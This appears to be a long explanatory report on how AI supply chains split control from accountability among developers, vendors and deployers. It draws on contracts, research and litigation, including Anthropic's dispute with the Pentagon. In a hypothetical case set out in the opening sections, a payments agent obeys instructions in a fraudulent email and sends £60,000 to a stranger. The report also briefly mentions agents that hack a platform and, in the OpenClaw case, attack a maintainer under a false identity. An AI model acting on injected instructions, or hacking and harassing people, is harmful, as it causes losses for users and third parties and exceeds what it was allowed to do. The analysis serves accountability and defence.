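# Aligning control and accountability for advanced AI across firms in a supply chain

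## How AI work split between firms separates control from accountability

An AI supply chain is the group of firms whose work goes into a deployed AI system. A chatbot on an insurer's website may use a language model that one company trained, run on servers that a second company owns, and be part of a product that a small software firm sells, and the insurer may have written none of it. Firms divide the work this way because few have the money, data and expertise to train a large model, while renting one is cheap. As a result, the firm that could have prevented a harm is often not the one that has to answer for it.

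### The firms and what each can do

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) charts which organisations supply which others. Cen and colleagues started from 36 providers of large models, searched the web month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 articles, press releases and company blogs. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without the names that rarely recur. A firm is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially helps the other's AI work, and the firm it supplies is downstream. Many firms are both. A cloud company, for example, may rent out servers, train its own models and sell finished applications, so the supply "chain" is really a web with loops. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the map leaves out private deals, which include the terms a developer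 negotiates with a large customer and therefore matter for questions of responsibility.

The *developer* trains the underlying model. It can retrain the model, cut off a customer, or tighten the safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and access limits meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. It knows the model's weak points better than anyone but generally knows little about the work the model does for customers. The *cloud host* owns the machines the model runs on. It can withdraw the service, but it usually sees accounts and computing load rather than the model's decisions. An outside *evaluator* tests the model's capabilities or safety, often before release. It sees only what the developer lets it see and relies on others to fix the faults it reports.

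Further down the supply chain, the *vendor* builds a product on the developer's model and sells it. The vendor picks the model, writes its standing instructions and decides which other software the model can operate. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the product in its own work. It chooses the task, decides who monitors the product and can switch it off, but can rarely inspect its inner workings.

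Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, describes a hospital that buys a tool for finding signs of cancer in lung X-rays. The tool's maker bought a speech model from another company to transcribe the doctors' comments. If that model transcribes a comment wrongly, the hospital is likely to notice first, but the speech company is the one that can fix the model. Brown argues that a firm in the hospital's position needs a way to pass the problem back to the supplier best placed to deal with it.

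### Control, accountability and liability

Control is the practical ability to change, limit, watch or stop what a system does. Whoever can switch the system off has control, whatever the contract says. Accountability is a duty to explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who describes a relationship in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum, such as a regulator or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

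Liability is the part of accountability that a court or a contract can enforce, usually in money. A firm can have this obligation without the others, or the others without it. A bank may have to explain a near miss to its supervisor even though nobody lost money. A supplier that has promised to cover a customer's losses may pay without explaining the fault or fixing it.

### A payment to the wrong account

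In a hypothetical case, a developer licenses a model to a vendor, the vendor builds a payments agent on it, and a bank offers the agent to its business customers for settling invoices. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as taking a goal from its user, working out the steps itself and acting directly on outside systems. A customer of the bank receives an email, apparently from a regular supplier, with new account details. The agent reads the email while matching invoices, treats the text as an instruction, updates the supplier's record and sends £60,000 to a stranger.

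| Firm | What it knew beforehand | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | In its own tests the model sometimes obeyed instructions buried in documents. It knew nothing of this bank. | Trained the model to resist such instructions; told vendors how often it still failed |
| Cloud host | Who was renting the machines | Very little, short of withdrawing the service |
| Evaluator | How an earlier version of the model did on general safety tests | Tested the model with payment tools attached, had anyone asked for that |
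| Vendor | The agent could edit account details. The developer's documents carried a general warning. | Removed the power to edit account details; built in a second check |
| Bank | A sudden change of account number is a familiar sign of fraud. It did not know the model's failure rate. | Held first payments to new accounts; set a limit; required a person's approval; declined the product |

The agent can cause this harm while staying within its limits, though agents do sometimes exceed them (Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 newspaper report that an OpenAI agent had hacked another platform). Money leaves the bank because a model that occasionally obeys a stray sentence also has the power to edit account details. The same model would do only modest damage if it just summarised documents, and the power to edit account details would be fairly harmless in a program that never took instructions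 from an email.

Reed and colleagues give this as one reason the organisation at the end of the chain may be unaware of a risk. The risk may exist only in the interaction, and so appear only in use. An upstream firm may also know about the risk and keep quiet for commercial reasons, or may have created it without realising. Yet regulators mostly address the firm that carries on the regulated activity, here the bank. Reed and colleagues argue that this firm therefore carries legal responsibility for risks it can neither understand nor control. Microsoft, a large supplier of cloud and AI services, paid for the research, though the conclusion that regulators should look further up the chain does not obviously favour large suppliers.

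In the payments case, "neither understand nor control" goes too far. The bank could not have retrained the model, but it knew about changed account numbers and could have held the payment for a day. It did not know the failure rate. If it had, it might have decided that a day's delay was worth the complaints from customers.

### Services that stay in the supplier's hands

Computer scientists and lawyers have long complained that when many people contribute to a product, it is hard to attribute an outcome to any of them, which they call the problem of many hands. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that AI has added to this problem. Traditionally, a software firm built a component into its product and shipped the whole. An AI model, by contrast, typically stays on infrastructure that its supplier owns or manages. The customer's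 product sends data to the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection through which one program sends requests to another, and the supplier's system computes and returns an answer. The supplier therefore runs part of the finished product every time anyone uses it, and can change that part after the sale.

The firms then depend on one another, though not equally. A supplier with thousands of customers loses little when one leaves, whereas the customer may have no product without the supplier. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the typical contract to this imbalance. Most customers get standard terms they cannot negotiate. The supplier keeps the right to change or withdraw the service as it likes, but disclaims responsibility for what happens through its use and tries to pass liability to firms downstream.

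Faults also pass down the chain. If a face recognition service performs poorly on some groups of people, every application that relies on it inherits the weakness. Downstream firms may find out only when something behaves oddly, and may still be unable to tell where in the chain the problem began. Cobbe and colleagues add that the chain can change each time it runs, because the result of one step may determine which service receives the data next. It may therefore be clear only afterwards which firms were involved.

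Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm cannot see who does what. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but it may have no way to find out about anyone further along the chain. In the payments case, the bank knows the vendor and has probably heard of the developer, but it may never learn which evaluator tested the model, or that nobody tested it with payment tools attached. The developer sees the vendor's account and has no particular reason to know that a bank is involved.

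Splitting AI work between firms undermines risk assessments, which regulators favour. Judging an AI system's risk requires knowing both how the model was made and where it is being used, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no firm knows enough about both. They suggest that suppliers could check who their customers are and what they intend to do, as financial firms do, or that firms could track data as it passes along the supply chain. They do not expect either measure to solve the problem, partly because customer checks may reach only a step or two along the chain.

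Cobbe and colleagues estimated by reasoning that a company can see one step, perhaps two, along its supply chain, but they did not survey firms to measure this. The estimate probably fits small customers best. A large bank may be able to see further because it can negotiate, while a start-up has to accept the standard terms. The paper also dates from 2023, and companies seem likely to see less far when they use the agents Reed and colleagues describe, which pick their own tools and recruit other agents as they work.

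### What 27 engineers said about whose job it is

Besides having a limited view along the chain, the people building the parts often regard the rest of it as somebody else's business. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and researchers on four continents, some at companies and universities and others contributing to open-source projects. The participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but they repeatedly said that dealing with it was a job for the next or previous step in the chain.

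People working on general tools tended to see no connection between their work and harm. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who assembled translation demonstrations from existing components did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was an open-source project, and he thought final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into operation. Nor did he think it was his job to deal with biased translations, because any engineer who picked up his work would already know about bias. Even a technical lead close to the finished product, at a firm selling virtual reality services to defence clients, was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users. He also worried about relying on a Facebook platform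 that he did not trust.

Widder and Nafus think these were sincere descriptions of how the work looked from the inside. They trace much of it to modularity, the practice of splitting a large program into self-contained parts that hide their workings from one another. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s because nobody can hold a whole large system in mind. Widder and Nafus think the habit spreads from code to people, so that an engineer who need not know what goes on inside the next module comes to feel that he need not know what the next company does either. Division of labour inside the firm also contributes. One participant had no time in his week for such questions because nobody above him had asked for it, and several teams handed the ethics paperwork to contractors. Growth makes the problem worse, since a firm that knows its first few clients in person cannot keep track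 of ten thousand. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an earlier study of developers in industry, also found that they left the main responsibility to the user.

There were exceptions. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported that the customer was using its software unethically. The participant who described this attributed the decision to the effect of public opinion on profits. Another team removed parts of a toolkit that would have made it easy to turn software that detects faces into software that identifies people by their faces. These steps did not give the suppliers full control over their customers, but they show that firms high in the chain could influence use further down, at least when they had a reason to.

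The researchers interviewed 27 people, whom they found through contacts, public email addresses and paid recruiting services, so the interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. The interviews also predate today's agents and record people's beliefs about control, which may be wrong. For example, the translation engineer relied on the next person to catch the bias, but that person may have had less access to the underlying components than he did.

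### Four things that have to meet

Reed and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, hold that a firm can coherently answer for a risk only if it has the knowledge and the ability to control it at the same time. Bovens's definition adds that something must follow from failure. The interviews suggest one more item, because where nobody has written down whose job a task is, each firm can honestly suppose that it belongs to a neighbour. Control and accountability are therefore aligned, for any given safety task, when one firm has all of these:

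- **Power to act.** It can change, limit, watch or stop the thing in question.
- **Information.** It knows enough about the risk to see when and how to act.
- **A stated duty.** A contract, law or rule says that the task is its job.
- **A consequence.** It loses something that matters to it if it fails.

The test applies to each task separately, so its result can differ within a single case. The bank can hold first payments to new accounts, has the information to do so, and will bear the loss if the customer gets a refund. It may lack only a rule requiring it to act. The developer can train the model to ignore orders hidden in emails and has the test results, but its contract is with the vendor, and standard terms may leave it with little to lose. Only the vendor can remove the agent's ability to edit account details, but it may not know how much depends on doing so.

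One way to close such a gap is to make the firm that has the power bear the consequence, for instance by making the developer share the loss. The other is to give more power to the firm that already bears the consequence, for instance by giving the bank a setting that stops the agent from editing account details at all. Both have side effects. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces the evidence a regulator needs to impose a penalty, while a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance. Heavier consequences may therefore lead firms to monitor less, leaving regulators with less information.

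Nguyen and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that in some arrangements nobody can answer for what an AI system does. They found seventeen of twenty warning signs in the case of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that attacked a software maintainer after he rejected its contribution. The agent worked under an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. The four-part test assumes there is a firm to apply it to, which is true when a bank, a vendor and a developer have signed contracts but may not be true in cases like this one.

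### Five views on who should answer

People who accept most of this still disagree about where the four things should come together. Some would have the developer keep control of its model and answer for it, because nobody else can change how the model behaves. Others put the duty on the business using the system, which chose the task and can switch the product off. Others would have the seller of the finished product answer to the customer for whatever its suppliers did. Another option is to divide the duties instead of making one firm answerable, naming for each safety task who does it, who checks it and who answers for it. Some doubt that firms will ever settle this among themselves and want outside rules and independent checks to assign responsibility.

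## The view that the model developer should keep control and answer for it

People who want developers to keep control of their models, and to answer for them, start from the fact that only the developer can retrain the model. In the payments case, the bank could have held the £60,000 for a day, but only the developer could have made the model better at ignoring orders hidden in an email.

### The case for the developer

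Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, bases his argument on how machine learning works. Someone has to choose the system's goal before training starts, and the system then finds its own way of reaching it. One of his examples is a US healthcare tool that helped decide which patients got extra care. Its designers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. A hospital could overrule the tool when it noticed an odd decision, but correcting the goal was the designers' job, and one correction could help every hospital that used the tool.

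Developers also tend to know more about how a model fails. They test it before release and hear from many customers, so they may recognise a pattern in what one bank would take for a freak accident. It would also be cheaper for the developer to make the model resist hidden instructions than for a hundred banks to each build a defence against them. However, a bad update would also reach all hundred banks.

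Hilbert would have the developer answer for a system's basic capabilities, tendencies and known ways of failing, judged by the developer's safety tests and the uses it could foresee. He also points to a gap in agency law, under which an employer answers for its staff. This law works well against a company that deploys an AI system, but it is unclear how far it applies to the company that trained the system. Liability may therefore fall on the deployer simply because the law applies to it more clearly. Hilbert would also hold the deployer responsible for the setting and safeguards it chooses, so his argument supports making developers answer for the model more than for everything people do with it.

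### Usage policies and customer checks

A usage policy is a developer's list of what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trains the public version of Claude to follow human values and intentions, and runs safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity as it happens. It also has a usage policy, which is the only one of these measures that depends on customers keeping a promise.

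Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the policy part of the contract. A customer may build Claude into products for its own users, but the customer and its users must follow the policy, and the customer is responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic enforces the policy on those users mainly through the customer. In the payments case, a developer with similar terms could warn the vendor or cut it off, but would have trouble singling out one of the bank's business customers.

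A promise gives the developer very little information about what customers are doing, so the terms also oblige customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. What Anthropic can see without asking depends partly on how the customer bought the model. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic normally has no access to what customers send or receive when they use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms, except with certain models it designates for safety review.

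A developer can check who a customer is more easily than what the customer does with the model. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue, by its own figures, to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A developer can look into a firm's ownership before selling to it and again when the ownership changes, but the firm can describe one use when it signs up and move to another a week later. Checks also become less effective further down the supply chain, as Cobbe and colleagues warned, so a developer that has verified the vendor may still know nothing about the bank.

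Neither measure would have prevented the loss of the £60,000. The vendor and the bank were honest firms using the agent for an ordinary purpose, and the stranger who sent the email was not a customer of any firm in the supply chain. Usage policies and identity checks deal with customers who mean harm or who use a model for something the developer thinks it unfit for. They do little about mistakes in permitted work, where the power to retrain matters most.

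### Access tiers

When a capability could do serious damage if misused, a developer can offer it to approved customers and sell everyone else a more limited version. OpenAI keeps the strongest cyber features of its GPT-6 Astra model for a small group of testers, and the generally available version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Under Anthropic's terms for such programmes, customers apply or receive an invitation, and must accept any extra conditions before getting access. Anthropic can suspend or end the programme, or one customer's place in it, with whatever notice, if any, the extra conditions require.

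Access tiers are easier to enforce than a usage policy because the general version of the model refuses restricted requests from everyone, so the developer does not have to rely on the customer's word. Requiring customers to apply for access also lets the developer ask who wants the capability and why. But the developer approves organisations, and anyone who steals an approved employee's login gets the same access as the employee.

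Tiered access puts those left outside at a disadvantage, because the skills that help an attacker break into software also help its owner repair it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and patching weaknesses, and said that the whole government was dealing with it. A developer that restricts such a model for good safety reasons also decides which companies and governments can defend themselves with it.

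### Suspending or withdrawing a model

A developer's quickest remedy is to suspend service. Anthropic can suspend some or all of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that someone is attacking the service, that the customer or any of its users is breaking the usage policy, or that the law forbids it to serve the customer. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the problem is over, but it accepts no liability for losses the suspension causes.

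The same clause lets Anthropic suspend a customer if serving it would become materially more expensive, even if the reason has nothing to do with safety. Anthropic can also end the contract without giving a reason on 30 days' notice, and can normally change the terms on the same notice. Customers may leave at any time, but that right is of little help to a vendor whose product needs the model.

Freedom from liability lets a developer act as soon as it suspects an attack, without worrying about a claim from a customer that turns out to be innocent, but it also gives the developer less reason to look for a narrower remedy. If the developer in the payments case cut off the vendor after the theft, every bank with the same agent would lose it, including banks that already put a hold on payments to new accounts. The developer would learn little from the suspension itself, though a customer that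 wants its service back has a strong reason to explain what it was doing.

The extent of this power depends on where the model runs. A developer can stop a model on its own servers within minutes. If the customer runs a separate copy, the developer may have to wait until the customer wants an update. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot take the copies back. The next case depended partly on this difference.

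### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The hardest test of developer control so far is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a software contractor. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes what followed, based on Anthropic's court petition. The Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy, and in September 2025 it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

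Amodei gave different reasons for those two limits. He argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, which is a judgement about the product that a developer is well placed to make. He opposed mass domestic surveillance mainly because he thinks it is incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life before the law adapts. He may well be right, but knowing its model gives a developer no special authority over what a government should be allowed to do. Anthropic's claim to control is therefore stronger for the first limit than for the second, where it rests on a supplier's ordinary freedom to decline a sale.

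On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department, publicly directed it to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Department then ended its own contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its other contractors from giving Anthropic subcontracts, so the dispute also affected firms that had no part in it. Anthropic complained in court that the Department was meanwhile requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

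The Department had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation before her was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that the Department's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1. As quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the legal question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

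The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The court had already noted in an April order in the same case that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The judges thus treated the developer's power to retrain a model as a risk to the customer, although that power is the best reason for leaving control with the developer.

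AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". It wants officials who answer to the public to set the terms of war. Like the supporters of developer control, AFPI wants one party to have both control and accountability, but it thinks that party should be the user. Anthropic had already addressed this point in a statement soon after Hegseth announced the designation, writing that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas". This distinction is fair as long as both sides agree on what counts as mass surveillance. If they disagreed about a particular operation, a developer with the final say on what the clause means would be ruling on that operation.

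The Department could have avoided the problem by changing suppliers. Amodei accepted its right to do so and offered to help with the handover, and Lin's ruling left the Department free to switch, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reported. The lawsuits concerned what the Department did beyond changing suppliers. The Department maintained that private companies should not restrict military operations at all.

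The dispute is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is a much wider ban than the two limits Anthropic describes. He may have been describing Anthropic's usual terms or an earlier stage of the talks.

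### OpenAI and Cursor

In the Pentagon dispute, the customer was stronger than the developer. OpenAI's dispute over Cursor shows what a developer can do to a vendor. Cursor is a popular tool for writing software that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which has included Elon Musk's AI company xAI since February 2026, agreed in June to buy the start-up behind Cursor for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters.

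On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to wind down Cursor's contract, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It alleged that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and stated that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI could act on these doubts because its custom agreement with Cursor let it cancel for a limited period after a change of owner. It also decided not to supply Cursor with future models, including Astra, which it was about to release.

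OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor has a plausible safety rationale. OpenAI usually relies on custom contracts to keep large partners within its rules, and a contract offers less protection when the other side has a record of breaking them. Commercial motives are just as plausible. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted Cursor to compete with coding products from OpenAI and others, and was already training a model jointly with it. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concludes that the withdrawal turns access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthens OpenAI's own coding product, Codex.

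The details don't show which motive mattered more. OpenAI praised the Cursor team's work and did not accuse it of misuse. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks, which would be odd if it feared imminent harm from the existing models. Withholding the more capable Astra fits the safety explanation better. According to IDC, programmers can still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor with their own API keys (the codes that identify a paying account). OpenAI may prefer this arrangement because it deals with each programmer directly, although the requests still pass through software that SpaceX owns.

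A developer that sells to vendors and also competes with them will often face this choice, and outsiders will often be unable to tell whether it acted for safety or business reasons. Anthropic's standard terms have a similar overlap, since they let it suspend customers either for breaching its usage policy or for using its services to build a competing product without its approval.

### What a developer can decide without knowing the context

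The main objection to developer control is that the developer does not know where its model will be used or under what conditions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into steep discounts. Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models and oversight, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. When the same system ran at the Wall Street Journal's offices, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

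The experiment was small and involved trivial sums, but the developer had designed the system and improved it after a failed trial, and it still learned little from success in its own building about how the system would perform in another. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in information between model developers, the firms that build on their models and the firms that use the result. A developer that took over every safety decision would make many of them without the information it needed.

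Supporters of developer control can reply that a developer doesn't need to run a deployment to set conditions for it. Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons has this form. If a model is too unreliable to choose targets alone, the developer can rule out that use without knowing anything about a particular mission. In the payments case, the developer could have told vendors that no agent may change a supplier's account details without a person's approval. It could have done so without knowing that the bank existed, and the rule would have stopped the theft if the person approving the change had phoned the supplier.

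This reply works when the developer can recognise the danger from the type of use. It is easy to write a rule about moving money or firing weapons, but not about the habits of one newsroom. The developer also needs a way to find out whether customers follow the rule. Conditions can also shift the developer's work to the customer. Anthropic's terms, for example, make the customer judge whether Claude's answers suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". A bank is probably the better judge of when a person should step in, but it would judge better if it knew how often the model obeys a stray instruction. A developer that sets conditions from a distance therefore needs to give customers the model's failure rates as well.

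### Whether developers accept the consequences

Developers have been much more willing to keep control than to answer for it. Anthropic, for example, keeps broad rights over how customers use Claude. But its suspension clause allows it to suspend access without requiring it to, so a vendor could not use that clause to argue that Anthropic should have cut off a dangerous user sooner. For most claims, Anthropic's liability to a customer is also capped at the fees of the past twelve months.

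OpenAI came closer to accepting a duty in its post about Cursor, where it wrote of "a new level of accountability" for how customers use Astra. But it did not name anyone who could demand an explanation, or any penalty if it fell short, so the statement expresses good intentions but does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability.

Developers can lose business over their decisions about control. Anthropic says that the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It was blacklisted for insisting on a limit, and nobody had to show that Claude had harmed anyone. A developer that loses a large customer when it refuses a use, but owes little when a permitted use goes wrong, has a financial reason to refuse less. Anthropic kept two limits under that pressure, after giving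 up the others during the talks.

Hilbert's allocation would make developers share the losses from failures they knew about. In the payments case, the developer had seen the model obey hidden instructions in its own tests, so it would owe part of the £60,000. That would give it a reason to retrain the model, or at least to give vendors the failure rate along with the general warning.

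## The view that the business using the system should answer for it

People who would make the deployer answer for an AI system point out that the deployer decides what the model can access, whatever the developer does to it. In the payments case, the bank chose to let an agent settle invoices and gave it access to real accounts.

### The case for the deployer

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide to liability for agents, points out that an agent is useful only if someone gives it passwords, accounts and sometimes payment details. The deployer normally grants this access. If the bank had let the agent prepare payments but not send them, the £60,000 would have stayed where it was, however badly the model behaved. Retraining makes failures rarer, but limits on access reduce the damage when one happens, even if it is a kind that nobody has discovered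 yet.

The deployer also knows who may get hurt. The developer's servers receive only some text about an invoice, while the bank knows that the payer is a small building firm with wages due on Friday, and that it has paid this supplier into the same account for six years. The bank can set stricter rules for that customer than for others, which a developer writing one rule for every bank could not do.

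A simple rule also helps customers who lose money. They have a contract with the bank and usually don't know which other firms were involved. If the bank could send them to the vendor, and the vendor to the developer, they would have to investigate a supply chain that even the bank cannot fully see. The bank also keeps the savings from automation. It answers for its clerks' mistakes, and if it did not answer for software doing the same work, it would have a reason to automate the riskiest jobs first.

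US law already tends to hold the business using the system responsible. Dickinson Wright cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others, which treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A company therefore cannot claim that its software acted on its own. Nearly every state has also adopted a law under which a contract made by software can bind a business even if no person reviewed it. Hacking laws are harder to apply, because they generally require intent and a company may not know that its agent broke into anything. Under a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, both the firms that build agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability for such break-ins.

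### Limits a deployer can set

The simplest measure is to give the agent no more access than its task needs. An agent that matches invoices has to read supplier records but rarely has to change them. The bank can allow one without the other only if the vendor's product has a setting for it. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, are one example of what a vendor can offer. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works in the apps its user connects. Users can write their own rules for it, and a separate check runs before it acts.

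The deployer can require a person's approval for riskier actions. A UK article on Mondaq, which carries law firms' advice, tells customers to demand approval checkpoints from their suppliers and the ability to monitor the agent. Some developers also require human review. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarified its requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that these now call for a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. The new policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Its high-risk requirements may not cover the payments agent, which pays companies' invoices, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies them to uses that could harm individuals.

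Approval can also become a formality. Someone who approves 300 payments a day will soon stop reading them. The check is more likely to work if the agent handles routine payments without approval and the approver sees the old account number beside the new one.

A spending limit works without anyone having to judge whether a payment is fraudulent. A £5,000 ceiling would have blocked the £60,000 transfer, though a thief could ask for twelve smaller payments unless the bank also limited the total going to any one payee. The ceiling would also hold up many legitimate invoices, so the bank would have to set a separate limit for each customer.

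A log of what the agent read and did lets the bank trace the payment back to the email and look for other customers who received the same message, though it will not stop the first theft. Without a log, the bank would also have almost no evidence in a dispute with a supplier. The bank has to prove that the supplier's breach caused the agent to act as it did. According to the UK article on Mondaq, this is hard with systems that may not behave the same way twice.

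Each agent needs a named owner who reads its log and can switch it off. A company cannot limit an agent it does not know about, and Dickinson Wright warns that employees sometimes deploy agents without the IT or legal department knowing. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes a similar problem with business accounts on Meta's platforms, many of which belong to marketing teams or outside agencies.

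These measures take up some of the time the agent saves, and a deployer will be tempted to drop them once the agent has worked well for a few months. The UK article recommends a trial period with agreed success criteria. A trial would at least show which approvals catch real mistakes, though not how the agent behaves when a thief starts writing to it.

### What standard contracts leave with the customer

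AI suppliers have largely written this view into their contracts. According to the UK article on Mondaq, many companies buy agents under ordinary software contracts with a few AI terms added. The supplier may promise to build the agent with reasonable care or in line with good industry practice, but usually does not guarantee what the agent does. The customer typically promises to keep its own data accurate and to have people review the agent's outputs and actions. If the supplier followed a sensible process, the customer will struggle to show that the supplier broke the contract.

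Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as of late November 2026, show how such clauses work together. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover another's losses from a named kind of claim. A liability cap limits how much one party can owe the other. The right-hand column shows how the terms would apply in the payments case if the developer had sold its model to the vendor under them.

| Clause | What Anthropic's terms provide | Effect in the payments case |
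|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The customer judges whether outputs suit its purpose and must warn its own users to check facts | The vendor had to decide whether the agent's work needed human review |
| Warranties | Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and does not promise that outputs are accurate or free of errors | A model that obeys a stray email breaks no promise about quality |
| Indemnity from Anthropic | Covers claims that permitted, paid use infringes intellectual property | Does not cover a stolen payment |
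| Indemnity from the customer | Covers outsiders' claims related to data the customer or its users supply, or to use that breaks certain rules, including the usage policy | The vendor may have to defend the developer |
| Liability cap | Twelve months' fees for either side, with lost profits excluded; indemnities are exempt | The vendor can recover no more than it paid that year |

The two indemnities cover very different risks. Suppose the bank's customer sued the developer directly for its £60,000. The fraudulent email was in the data that the vendor's product sent to the model, so the developer could ask the vendor to defend the case and pay the whole judgment. If the vendor sued the developer over the same email, it could recover at most the £15,000 it had paid in fees that year. The vendor could argue that the developer was to blame, since the indemnity does not apply to the extent that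 a claim arises from the developer's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract. But selling a model that sometimes obeys hidden instructions, with a general warning, may not amount to any of these.

Even the protection against intellectual property claims is limited for vendors, because Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service with other technology, and such combinations are what vendors sell. Customers are also responsible for their users' conduct, so Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) advises companies that run public chatbots on Claude to check whether their own terms of use cover conduct that would break Anthropic's policy.

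Under OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses, dated 1 January 2026, OpenAI and the customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors", as quoted by Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI providers to accept duties of loyalty to their users. In law, an agent is a person or firm that acts for another party, and that party may have to answer for what the agent does. xAI's enterprise terms contain a similar denial, while Anthropic's Commercial Terms have none. OpenAI adds in its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, that its rules do not replace legal requirements or professional duties, so a bank using OpenAI's models would still have to satisfy its regulator.

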